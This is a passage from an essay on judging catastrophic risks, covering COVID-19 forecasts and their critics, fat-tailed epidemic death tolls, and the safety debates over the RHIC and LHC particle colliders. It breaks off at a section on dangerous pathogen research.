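On 26 January 2020, when China had reported about 2,000 COVID-19 cases, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for immediate restrictions on travel. It argued that modern transport would spread the virus faster than past epidemics suggested, and that contact tracing and isolation would be overwhelmed once there were many infections. Nobody yet knew whether people without symptoms could pass the virus on. If they could, checking travellers' temperatures would fail, so the paper favoured keeping people apart, which would work either way.

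About a month later, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the growing fear to a bias in people's thinking. In a column for Bloomberg Opinion, he called it "probability neglect", the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is. In an experiment he described, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. Sunstein thought that most people in Europe and North America had little reason to worry about catching the virus, and recommended telling them how low their risk was.

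That was true of an individual's risk on the day he wrote, when the United States had about 60 confirmed cases. But the experiment is a poor model of a new epidemic, because the participants knew the probability and it stayed the same. Sunstein began his column by saying that nobody could specify the size of the threat, and a reply in UnHerd asked how he could then know that people's fear was exaggerated.

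His comparison with familiar illnesses also had a flaw that Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo identified in similar comparisons with car accidents (*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, 2020). One person's fatal crash does not make a neighbour's crash more likely, but one infection leads to others. Cancelling a trip therefore also protects other people, which a calculation of the traveller's own risk leaves out.

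Sunstein changed his advice on 26 March in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, which supported expensive precautions. He still used cost-benefit analysis and rejected the precautionary principle, but he now considered where the growth in cases was leading instead of the current number, as he had in February. He cited two economists at the University of Chicago who had estimated that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months, a benefit of more than $8 trillion even after counting older people's lives at a lower value. A team at the University of Wyoming put the net benefit of stricter measures at about $5 trillion.

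### The 10,000-death calculation

On 17 March the epidemiologist John Ioannidis made a more careful case for restraint in *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020). He argued that governments were making drastic decisions without knowing how many people had the virus. He called the World Health Organization's reported death rate of 3.4% meaningless because most people with mild infections had never been tested. He instead used data from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship on which seven of about 700 infected people had died. After adjusting for the passengers' age, he thought the American death rate could reasonably be between 0.05% and 1% of those infected.

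He then supposed that 0.3% of infected people would die and that 1% of Americans would catch the virus:

330 million × 1% × 0.3% ≈ 10,000 deaths

If nobody had been testing for a new virus, he added, that number might have passed for a slightly bad flu season.

Ioannidis's death rate of 0.3% was somewhat low, but his serious error was to assume that only 1% of people would be infected, without giving any reason for growth to stop there. If 60% were infected, the same death rate would give about 600,000 deaths. Someone who gave that outcome only a 10% chance, and the 1% outcome a 90% chance, should have expected about 68,000 deaths. Ehrlich had also assumed that growth would soon hit a limit, but he thought reaching it would mean famine, whereas the limit Ioannidis assumed would have kept deaths low.

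Evidence from Italy was also available. By the day the column appeared, Italy had reported about 2,500 deaths, equivalent to nearly 14,000 in a country the size of the United States, and the number was still rising fast. Reichmann (2020) made this comparison in a *Letter to the Editor* about two weeks later, when Italy's count had passed 11,500.

Ioannidis had also asked whether the 68 American deaths recorded by 16 March could grow to 680, then 6,800, 68,000 and 680,000, or whether that was "bad science fiction". Fourteen doublings turn 68 into 1.1 million. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports that the country recorded more than a million deaths, and cites the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

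Ioannidis later said that 10,000 had been the optimistic end of a range and that he had meant to convey uncertainty. The neurologist Jonathan Howard disputes this in Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths*, pointing out that the column mentioned a pessimistic scenario of 40 million deaths worldwide only to say that Ioannidis did not endorse it. On 9 April Ioannidis explicitly estimated that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season, and the count passed 40,000 before the end of the month. He admitted that this was "so wrong" and called himself a fool for saying it, though he blamed part of the error on changes in how deaths were counted and on failures to protect nursing homes.

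Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* defended him as a scientist who met a brutal reaction for asking for better evidence. The magazine later apologised for several errors in the article. His request for random testing was sound, and he was right that the official death rate was too high. But he applied his caution unevenly, asking for data before governments imposed lockdowns while warning, without any data, that long lockdowns might put billions of lives at stake.

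### Experiments on exponential growth

People underestimated exponential growth long before the pandemic. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an index of pollution rising exponentially and asked them to extend it. Most answers fell far below the correct value.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested Americans in late March 2020 for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth*. Participants tended to describe the recent growth in cases as if about the same number had been added each day. Conservatives did so more than liberals. In two further experiments, the researchers explained the error to some participants or helped them avoid it. Those participants estimated higher growth and expressed more support for social distancing than the others.

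The way officials present the numbers also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked people to estimate the effect of measures that slow the spread of a disease. Most participants drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. They did better when growth was described by its doubling time instead of its daily percentage. The median answer was correct when participants were asked how much time the measures would gain before cases reached a given level.

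These experiments measured participants' understanding and opinions, but not their later behaviour. In a separate survey, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar found that people who underestimated growth more also reported following safety measures less. This correlation cannot show that correcting the error would have changed their behaviour, which may also have depended on things like whether they had to go to work.

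Teaching people that exponential curves rise faster than they expect improves their judgement only while growth is still far from its limit. It would have made Ehrlich's readers more alarmed in 1968, when they needed to hear about the feedbacks that slow population growth.

### Are pandemic deaths fat-tailed?

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Human height does not have a fat tail, because no single person can noticeably change the average of a large crowd, but epidemic death tolls do. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death, which killed an estimated 137.5 million, accounted for over a third of all the deaths.

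They fitted a power law to the largest epidemics, meaning that the chance of an epidemic killing at least x people falls in proportion to

x^(−α)

Cirillo and Taleb estimated α at about 0.62, which means that roughly one in four of the epidemics that reach any large size go on to reach ten times that size. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the historical record jumps whenever an epidemic sets a new record. Deaths cannot exceed the world population. After allowing for this limit, they calculated an average of about 20 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold of 200,000, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data.

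Exponential growth can itself produce such a tail. Suppose an epidemic starts with 100 cases and its growth rate is equally likely to be 15% or 25% a day. At the middle rate of 20%, continuous growth gives about 300,000 cases after 40 days. But the slower rate gives 40,000 and the faster one 2.2 million, so the average is 1.1 million, nearly four times the middle forecast. Taleb and colleagues show that if the growth rate r is random and the chance that it exceeds y is e^(−λy), then the chance that e^r exceeds x is x^(−λ), which is a power law. Their argument applies while growth is far from its limit. Close to the limit, high outcomes are constrained and errors in the growth rate matter much less.

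In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral accepts that epidemics vary enormously in size but doubts that anyone can establish the shape of the tail. He fitted a log-normal distribution to the same data. This distribution also allows very large epidemics, but it has a finite average and its probabilities eventually fall faster than those of a power law. The 72 epidemics he simulated from it passed the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for a power law. A power law described the real data about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

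The choice matters most for outcomes nobody has observed. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) tried several ways of capping deaths at world population. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the average death toll ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million, depending on the method. Under a simple power law, about one in 700 such epidemics would kill more people than the world contains. Cirillo and Taleb's method moves these impossible cases to just below the limit, so it gives considerable weight to pandemics that kill nearly everyone. Corral calls this unphysical. Even Cirillo and Taleb's own uncertainty range for α includes values above 1, at which the average would be finite without any cap.

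Neither side's model supports treating a pandemic like an ordinary accident with a predictable annual toll. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, 2021) used a record of epidemics since 1600 and also found that their probability declines slowly with size. It estimated that a person has a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime, and that, at the current rate, one as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 400 years. The claim that pandemics are an existential risk depends on the probability of pandemics larger than any in the historical record. The later section on decision rules discusses how fat tails affect cost-benefit analysis.

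### Where alarm over COVID-19 overshot

Norman and colleagues were right to recommend early restrictions. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, though an island nation can close its borders more easily than most countries. But they also wrote that humanity was close to conditions in which extinction becomes certain, and that a failure to reduce mobility would "eventually cost everything".

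Even a small risk of extinction adds up if people run it repeatedly, and larger risks add up faster. But COVID-19 could not have come close to ending humanity. Even if it had infected everyone alive and killed 1% of them, or about 80 million people, 99% would have survived. The researchers also mistook the reported death rate for an underestimate, because deaths come later than diagnoses. That delay did lower the rate, but undetected mild cases raised it much more.

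Some official forecasts were far too high. On 24 March Governor Andrew Cuomo said New York State might need 140,000 hospital beds, but the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked at just under 19,000 in April. Some hospitals were still overwhelmed, and Howard remembers refrigerated trucks outside his own because the morgue was full. Chin, Samia and colleagues found in *A case study in model failure* that only about a tenth of four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York were within 10% of the recorded number.

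COVID-19 forecasters had better data, but their forecasts were still often wrong. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the case models listed by the CDC did worse than assuming no change. Models often underestimated cases too. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, fewer than half of the forecasts made during the growth phases of three major waves had 95% ranges that contained the actual result. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) uses errors like these to criticise policies based on models. Poor forecasts weaken the case for fine-tuned measures, but they are not a reason to expect a mild epidemic.

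The harm from precautions was also easy to underestimate. Long school closures set children back by about a third of a school year on average, according to a 2023 review by Betthäuser and colleagues. A contributor to the legal blog Balkinization (2020) estimated that an American shutdown on 8 March, about a week earlier than the real one, would have cost $40 billion and brought $34 billion in health benefits. The contributor acknowledges that slightly different assumptions would reverse the result, so it is weak evidence against acting earlier. But it does show that the right date was not obvious to everyone who counted costs, even with hindsight.

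On 16 March researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the virus could kill 2.2 million Americans if nobody changed their behaviour. This best-known of the alarming forecasts is often unfairly listed among the failures, even though people did change their behaviour within days. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* explains that a dire prediction can alter behaviour and so prevent the outcome it describes.

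Ehrlich's supporters use the same defence, and it needs the same check. In 2020 people changed their behaviour after the warnings, and this slowed the spread by a known mechanism. More than a million Americans still died. The fall in fertility and the new crops, however, had begun before Ehrlich's book. Taleb and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have responded to it. A forecaster can predict what will happen if people do nothing and what will happen if they act, and observers can test the second prediction.

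### What failed warnings can prove

In early 2020, anyone who wanted to dismiss a pandemic warning could cite past examples. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and the vaccine gave several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disorder. In 2005 a United Nations official said that bird flu might kill up to 150 million people. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than governments had feared.

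Three failures are too few to prove much. By the statistical standard used for nuclear near misses, this kind of warning could still be right up to 63% of the time after three failures in three attempts. After twenty failures and no successes, the limit is 14%, but a 14% chance of a pandemic would still justify considerable expense. These limits assume that all the warnings were equally likely to be right, which is doubtful when the warnings concern different viruses.

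Failed warnings are better evidence about the people who made them and their reasoning than about unrelated dangers. Later editions of *The Population Bomb* postponed the predicted famines to the 1980s, but they did not happen then either. Readers had good reason to stop trusting Ehrlich's famine forecasts, particularly as he kept underestimating how much food farmers could grow, but his failure gave them no evidence about whether a virus would spread.

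Survivorship bias makes the record of human extinction warnings even less informative, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. A long list of failed warnings still justifies asking how the predicted catastrophe would happen before taking drastic action, especially when the action harms people who have not agreed to it, as in India.

A failed warning is most useful when it shows which feedback the forecaster missed, because others can then ask whether the same feedback would work in time in a new case. Simon was right that people overcome shortages by inventing solutions. In 2020 they developed a vaccine in less than a year, faster than ever before, but about 300,000 Americans had died by the time the first Americans received it outside a trial, in December.

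## Particle colliders: how small a chance of destroying the Earth is small enough

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and makes them collide so physicists can study what comes out. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and newspapers asked whether the machine might destroy the Earth. The question returned in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Hardly any physicists thought a disaster was likely, but physicists and their critics disagreed about how safe such an experiment has to be and how much to trust an argument that it is safe.

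### What people feared

The alarm over RHIC began in July 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets in *Scientific American*. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but a surge of media inquiries followed, which Johnson (2016) describes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an atom. One with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that such a strangelet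 would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might then consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, RHIC would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely.

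Physicists also considered vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

The main fear in the LHC debate was that the collider would create a black hole. According to Einstein's theory, gravity between colliding particles is far too weak for any collider to make one. But in some theories space has extra dimensions, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s but nobody has observed directly. A black hole that failed to evaporate might stay inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

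### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some have far more energy than any collider can provide. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays had struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. They expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. The equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes had therefore already taken place on the Earth, and about 10^31 in the visible universe.

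But cosmic rays and colliders could produce strangelets at very different speeds, as Dar and colleagues had explained in 1999. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, whatever the collision produces flies onward at almost the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break apart when it next hit a nucleus. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest and might survive. The Moon's long existence could therefore be poor evidence that RHIC was safe.

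Dar and colleagues looked for head-on collisions in nature instead, and found them where two cosmic rays meet in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. The chance that a single RHIC collision would make a dangerous strangelet therefore had to be below about 10^−19. With 2 × 10^10 collisions a year for ten years, the chance of disaster had to be below

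10^−19 × 2 × 10^10 × 10 = 2 × 10^−8

or one in 50 million.

### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of one in 50 million is a risk bound, an upper limit that evidence places on a probability, rather than an estimate of the probability itself. The supernova record is equally consistent with a risk of one in 50 million and with no risk at all, and Kent stresses that the true risk is zero if present theories are correct. But people who have only the bound to go on should ask whether they would still proceed if the risk were as high as the bound.

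Dar and colleagues overlooked this when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At the highest rate their bound allows, the expected number of disasters over that period is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake. They derived bounds on the risk from the survival of the Moon, and the first version of their paper said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they refined the calculation and got bounds between 2 × 10^−11 and 10^−5, depending on how strangelets behave. They also dropped the reassuring phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorise the experiment based on the revised paper. Its website still directed readers to the first version in April 2003.

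Even the revised bounds are weaker than they look. They are set at the level of risk that would produce, on average, one fatal strangelet in the Moon's lifetime, but the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level. Under the 5% standard used earlier for nuclear war, the bounds would be three times as high.

The supernova bound also depends on strangelets being long-lived. If they decayed after, say, a millionth of a second, those made in space would disappear before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to do damage. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) discusses gaps of this kind but adds that they do not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues made the same point in their own defence and said they relied mainly on theory. That is reasonable, but it means the case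 for safety was only as reliable as the theory.

### Kent's limits

The bound on RHIC's risk, 2 × 10^−8, is 150 times lower than Compton's reported limit for the first atomic test, but Kent still thought it far too high. With about six billion people alive when he wrote, a risk of that size means 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people.

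The second claim assumes that people are averse to risk when lives are at stake, but they aren't always. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 78% of participants preferred a two-in-three chance that 600 people would die to the certain death of 400. Someone with the same preference could accept the collider and refuse to kill 120 people. But Kent's comparison requires only that the two choices be equally bad, and a person who thinks the gamble is better should explain why.

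Kent then looked for a limit in existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste called for reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. They applied to small groups of people living near a site, and Kent assumed that an accident would kill about five of them. To keep the expected deaths from a collider equally low, the yearly chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below

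10^−6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15

Kent turned the guidelines' limit on individual risk into a limit on total deaths. This matters because a collider at the RHIC bound would expose each person to a risk of two in a billion a year, 500 times lower than one in a million. A limit on individual risk ignores how many people would die together, so I think he was right to make the change, but British regulators had not made that choice.

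Kent's strictest limit takes future generations into account. If ten billion people were alive at any time, each living for 100 years, there would be 10^17 lives over the next billion years. That is about ten million times the number of people now living, so the limit falls to 10^−22 a year. Kent noted that the British guidelines also gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But those guidelines protect people who will exist from harm, whereas destroying the Earth would prevent future people from existing. Kent acknowledged that it is hard to say who bears that loss.

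Nuclear and industrial regulators already had rules for large accidents, but extending those rules to the whole world does not settle what chance of destroying the Earth is acceptable either. The table also includes two limits calculated by extending the British and Dutch lines from the section on nuclear power to six billion deaths.

| Standard | Highest yearly chance of destroying the Earth |
|---|---|
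| British waste guideline, read as a limit on each person's risk | 10^−6 |
| No greater than the risk from a large asteroid | 10^−9 |
| British line for large accidents, extended | 2 × 10^−12 |
| British waste guideline, read as a limit on expected deaths | 10^−15 |
| The same, counting future lives | 10^−22 |
| Dutch line for large accidents, extended | 3 × 10^−23 |
| *For comparison: the supernova bound for RHIC* | *2 × 10^−9* |

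The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 1,000 at 100 deaths and by a factor of about 60 billion at six billion deaths. Regulators chose the slopes with factories and reactors in mind, so the lines are little help in deciding how to treat extinction.

### The objections

The most obvious objection to Kent's argument is that it ignores the benefits of the research. He replied that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already includes the benefits, since people would not accept those deaths in exchange for everything RHIC might discover. He conceded more about the limit of 10^−15, because basic research might lead to a discovery that saves enormous numbers of lives, and the chance of this could easily exceed 10^−15. But research might also lead to new dangers that nobody can foresee. Benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and physicists had told the public that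 the risk was negligible.

Others told Kent that such strict limits would stop far more than colliders. He answered that nobody had yet shown this, and that it was too early to give up. He thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds for RHIC a great deal. He accepted that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

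Several people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The upper bound on RHIC's risk derived from supernovae is twice the asteroid limit.

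Kent quotes Álvaro De Rújula, who had helped derive the supernova bound, as telling *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But Kent had said that his figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit on expected deaths, calculated from an upper limit on the probability. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had presented the figure as a forecast. The Brookhaven reviewers gave a better reply, which was that theory made the true risk far smaller than the bound.

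### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much reassurance such an argument can provide. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. This is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so the total probability is

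P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The risk is now one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Calling a catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did, makes the first term zero but does not change the second.

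A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics papers may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

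"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which supplies heat inside the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

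The formula is a basic rule of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers. The hardest to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. If the argument did have such a flaw, the chance of disaster would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

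I think they were too cautious here. If the safety argument is flawed, we are back to what we would have believed without it, because the flaw itself is not evidence of danger. A strangelet disaster, for instance, needs four unlikely conditions. If these were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000, well below 0.15%. Even this gives a total risk of 10^−8, or 65 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive. To meet Kent's limit of 10^−15, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 10^−11, and no one could claim to know that it is.

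### Whether the formula forbids everything

If a tiny chance of error is enough to make an activity unacceptable, the formula might seem to prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil with a disaster, so holding on to it is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

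Physicists had described specific ways in which running a collider might cause a disaster, but none in which leaving it off would, so the two risks do not cancel out. This answers the pencil objection, but the answer depends heavily on which mechanisms count as plausible. An imaginative critic can invent a mechanism for almost any experiment. If we gave each one a one-in-a-thousand chance, a few thousand of them would make disaster seem almost certain. A mechanism deserves weight only to the extent that it follows from physics that people have independent reason to believe.

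Another objection is that uncertainty could make the risk lower as well as higher. This is true of a moderate estimate, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true value has far more room to be higher than lower.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept the report's figure, the remaining 10% would put the risk at

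0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−7

which is still about 100 times the reported figure.

### How independent arguments help

A second argument can cover the cases in which the first one fails. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) for combining arguments in this way.

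Its first argument is that microscopic black holes should decay at once. Hawking's theory of black hole radiation predicts this, and so does a general principle of quantum physics. If colliding particles can combine into a black hole, the black hole should be able to break up into the same kinds of particles.

Even if black holes did not evaporate, most of those produced by quarks would be electrically charged, because quarks are charged. Cosmic rays would have been making such black holes for billions of years, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, the Sun. Since the Earth and Sun have survived, black holes from a collider would be dangerous only if they lost their charge quickly but did not evaporate. Physicists expect similar quantum effects to cause both charge loss and evaporation.

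A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made at the LHC might be trapped. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is therefore not evidence that the LHC is safe from this risk, so Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of stars. Many of these are dense enough to stop a neutral black hole.

How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, growth inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun will last. If it is more, black holes could grow faster, but those made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars known to have survived for a billion years or more. The survival of these stars rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so both arguments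 cover distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

The three arguments are only partly independent. The first two rely on closely related quantum physics and could fail together. The third is the most valuable addition because it relies mostly on astronomy and the ordinary behaviour of matter. But the same two people wrote all three, and one of them, Mangano, worked at CERN. He was also one of the five people who wrote CERN's official safety review, which drew on his study. A separate team could have checked the calculations without being prone to the same oversights.

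The history of the black hole question gives some idea of how often such arguments fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that colliders could not make black holes. Theories with extra dimensions undermined that claim, and in 2003 a CERN group argued instead that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation. After some physicists questioned whether black holes must always evaporate, CERN made a more complex argument in 2008.

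Johnson takes these changes as a sign that the question is harder than CERN's reassurances suggested. The changes do make one in a thousand look too low as an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. But each time, physicists found new reasons for the same conclusion, which suggests that a flaw in one argument seldom means the danger is real.

### Evidence that only survivors can collect

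*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out that the survivorship bias in estimates of natural extinction risk also weakens arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed most planets, everyone who asked about the danger would live on a planet that had survived.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to bodies whose destruction would have left people alive. The other planets still orbit the Sun, and astronomers can see stars about ten billion years old. The white dwarfs in the 2008 study are good evidence for the same reason.

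Vacuum decay is harder to assess. The bubble would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could watch it destroy another star before it reached them too. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had already taken place where a resulting bubble would have reached us by now. RHIC would add only 2 × 10^11, so the Brookhaven reviewers put its chance of triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10^−36. This was apparently the strongest bound in the debate, but it is weaker than it seemed, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if any of the earlier collisions had produced a bubble.

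Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. By the survival formula used earlier for natural extinction, if such disasters came more than once every 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one in 1,000 observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. The natural rate is therefore probably no more than about one in a billion a year. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural events would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, and concluded that the accelerator risk was below 10^−12 a year.

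Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, argues that most disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed. A strangelet that arrived before the Earth existed, for example, would have been gone by the time the planet formed. A planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is then the same whenever it formed, so its formation date cannot be used to estimate the risk. This is right about strangelets and black holes, but not about vacuum decay, which would prevent any planet from later forming in the region it destroyed. Vacuum decay is also the only case in which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the formation-date argument.

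Kent's other, more damaging criticism is that, on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, accelerators might cause disasters a tenth as often as nature does, rather than a thousandth. That raises the bound to 10^−10 a year, which would allow 0.6 expected deaths a year. He also objected to calling even 10^−12 "reassuringly small", since it is 1,000 times his limit.

Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected its safety case for survivorship. RHIC ran safely for about 25 years in all, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 12%, even before allowing for survivorship.

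### The courts

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the LHC until its safety had been studied further. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the American government had paid for less than a tenth of the project and did not control it. An appeal failed in 2010. Suing CERN itself was no easier, since it has legal immunity in Switzerland and France. Also in 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint because the woman who brought it had not coherently explained how the LHC would cause a disaster.

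In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) doubted that any lawsuit would reach a ruling on whether the LHC was safe, and explained why a judge would struggle to make one. Courts usually decide whether to stop an activity by comparing the possible harms, but the end of the world is so great a harm that it dominates the comparison even if it is extremely unlikely. Judges also rely on expert witnesses, and almost every physicist who understood the question depended on the field for their career.

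Johnson's later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, proposed that judges examine the people who assessed the risk and how they worked. A judge could ask whether the assessors had a conflict of interest, whether their institutions had put pressure on them, and whether their argument relied on untested theory. Even a judge who doesn't understand black holes could see that four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety review worked at CERN.

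A conflict of interest is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it is not evidence that a machine is dangerous. As far as anyone can tell, the physicists at CERN were right that the LHC was safe. A judge who ordered an independent review would also need a standard for how much remaining risk was acceptable. Kent had urged governments and laboratories to agree on one before anybody proposed the next experiment, and to have people with no stake in the result check the experiment against it. When the LHC began high-energy collisions in March 2010, CERN had not published such a limit.

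## Research on dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

Scientists study dangerous microbes to learn how to prevent and treat disease, but an accident in their laboratories can start an outbreak. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to strains from around 1950 spread across the world. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, so many virologists think this one had been stored frozen and escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

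Biologists can now give microbes properties they lack in nature. Someone has to decide whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk, often before anyone has good evidence about either.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

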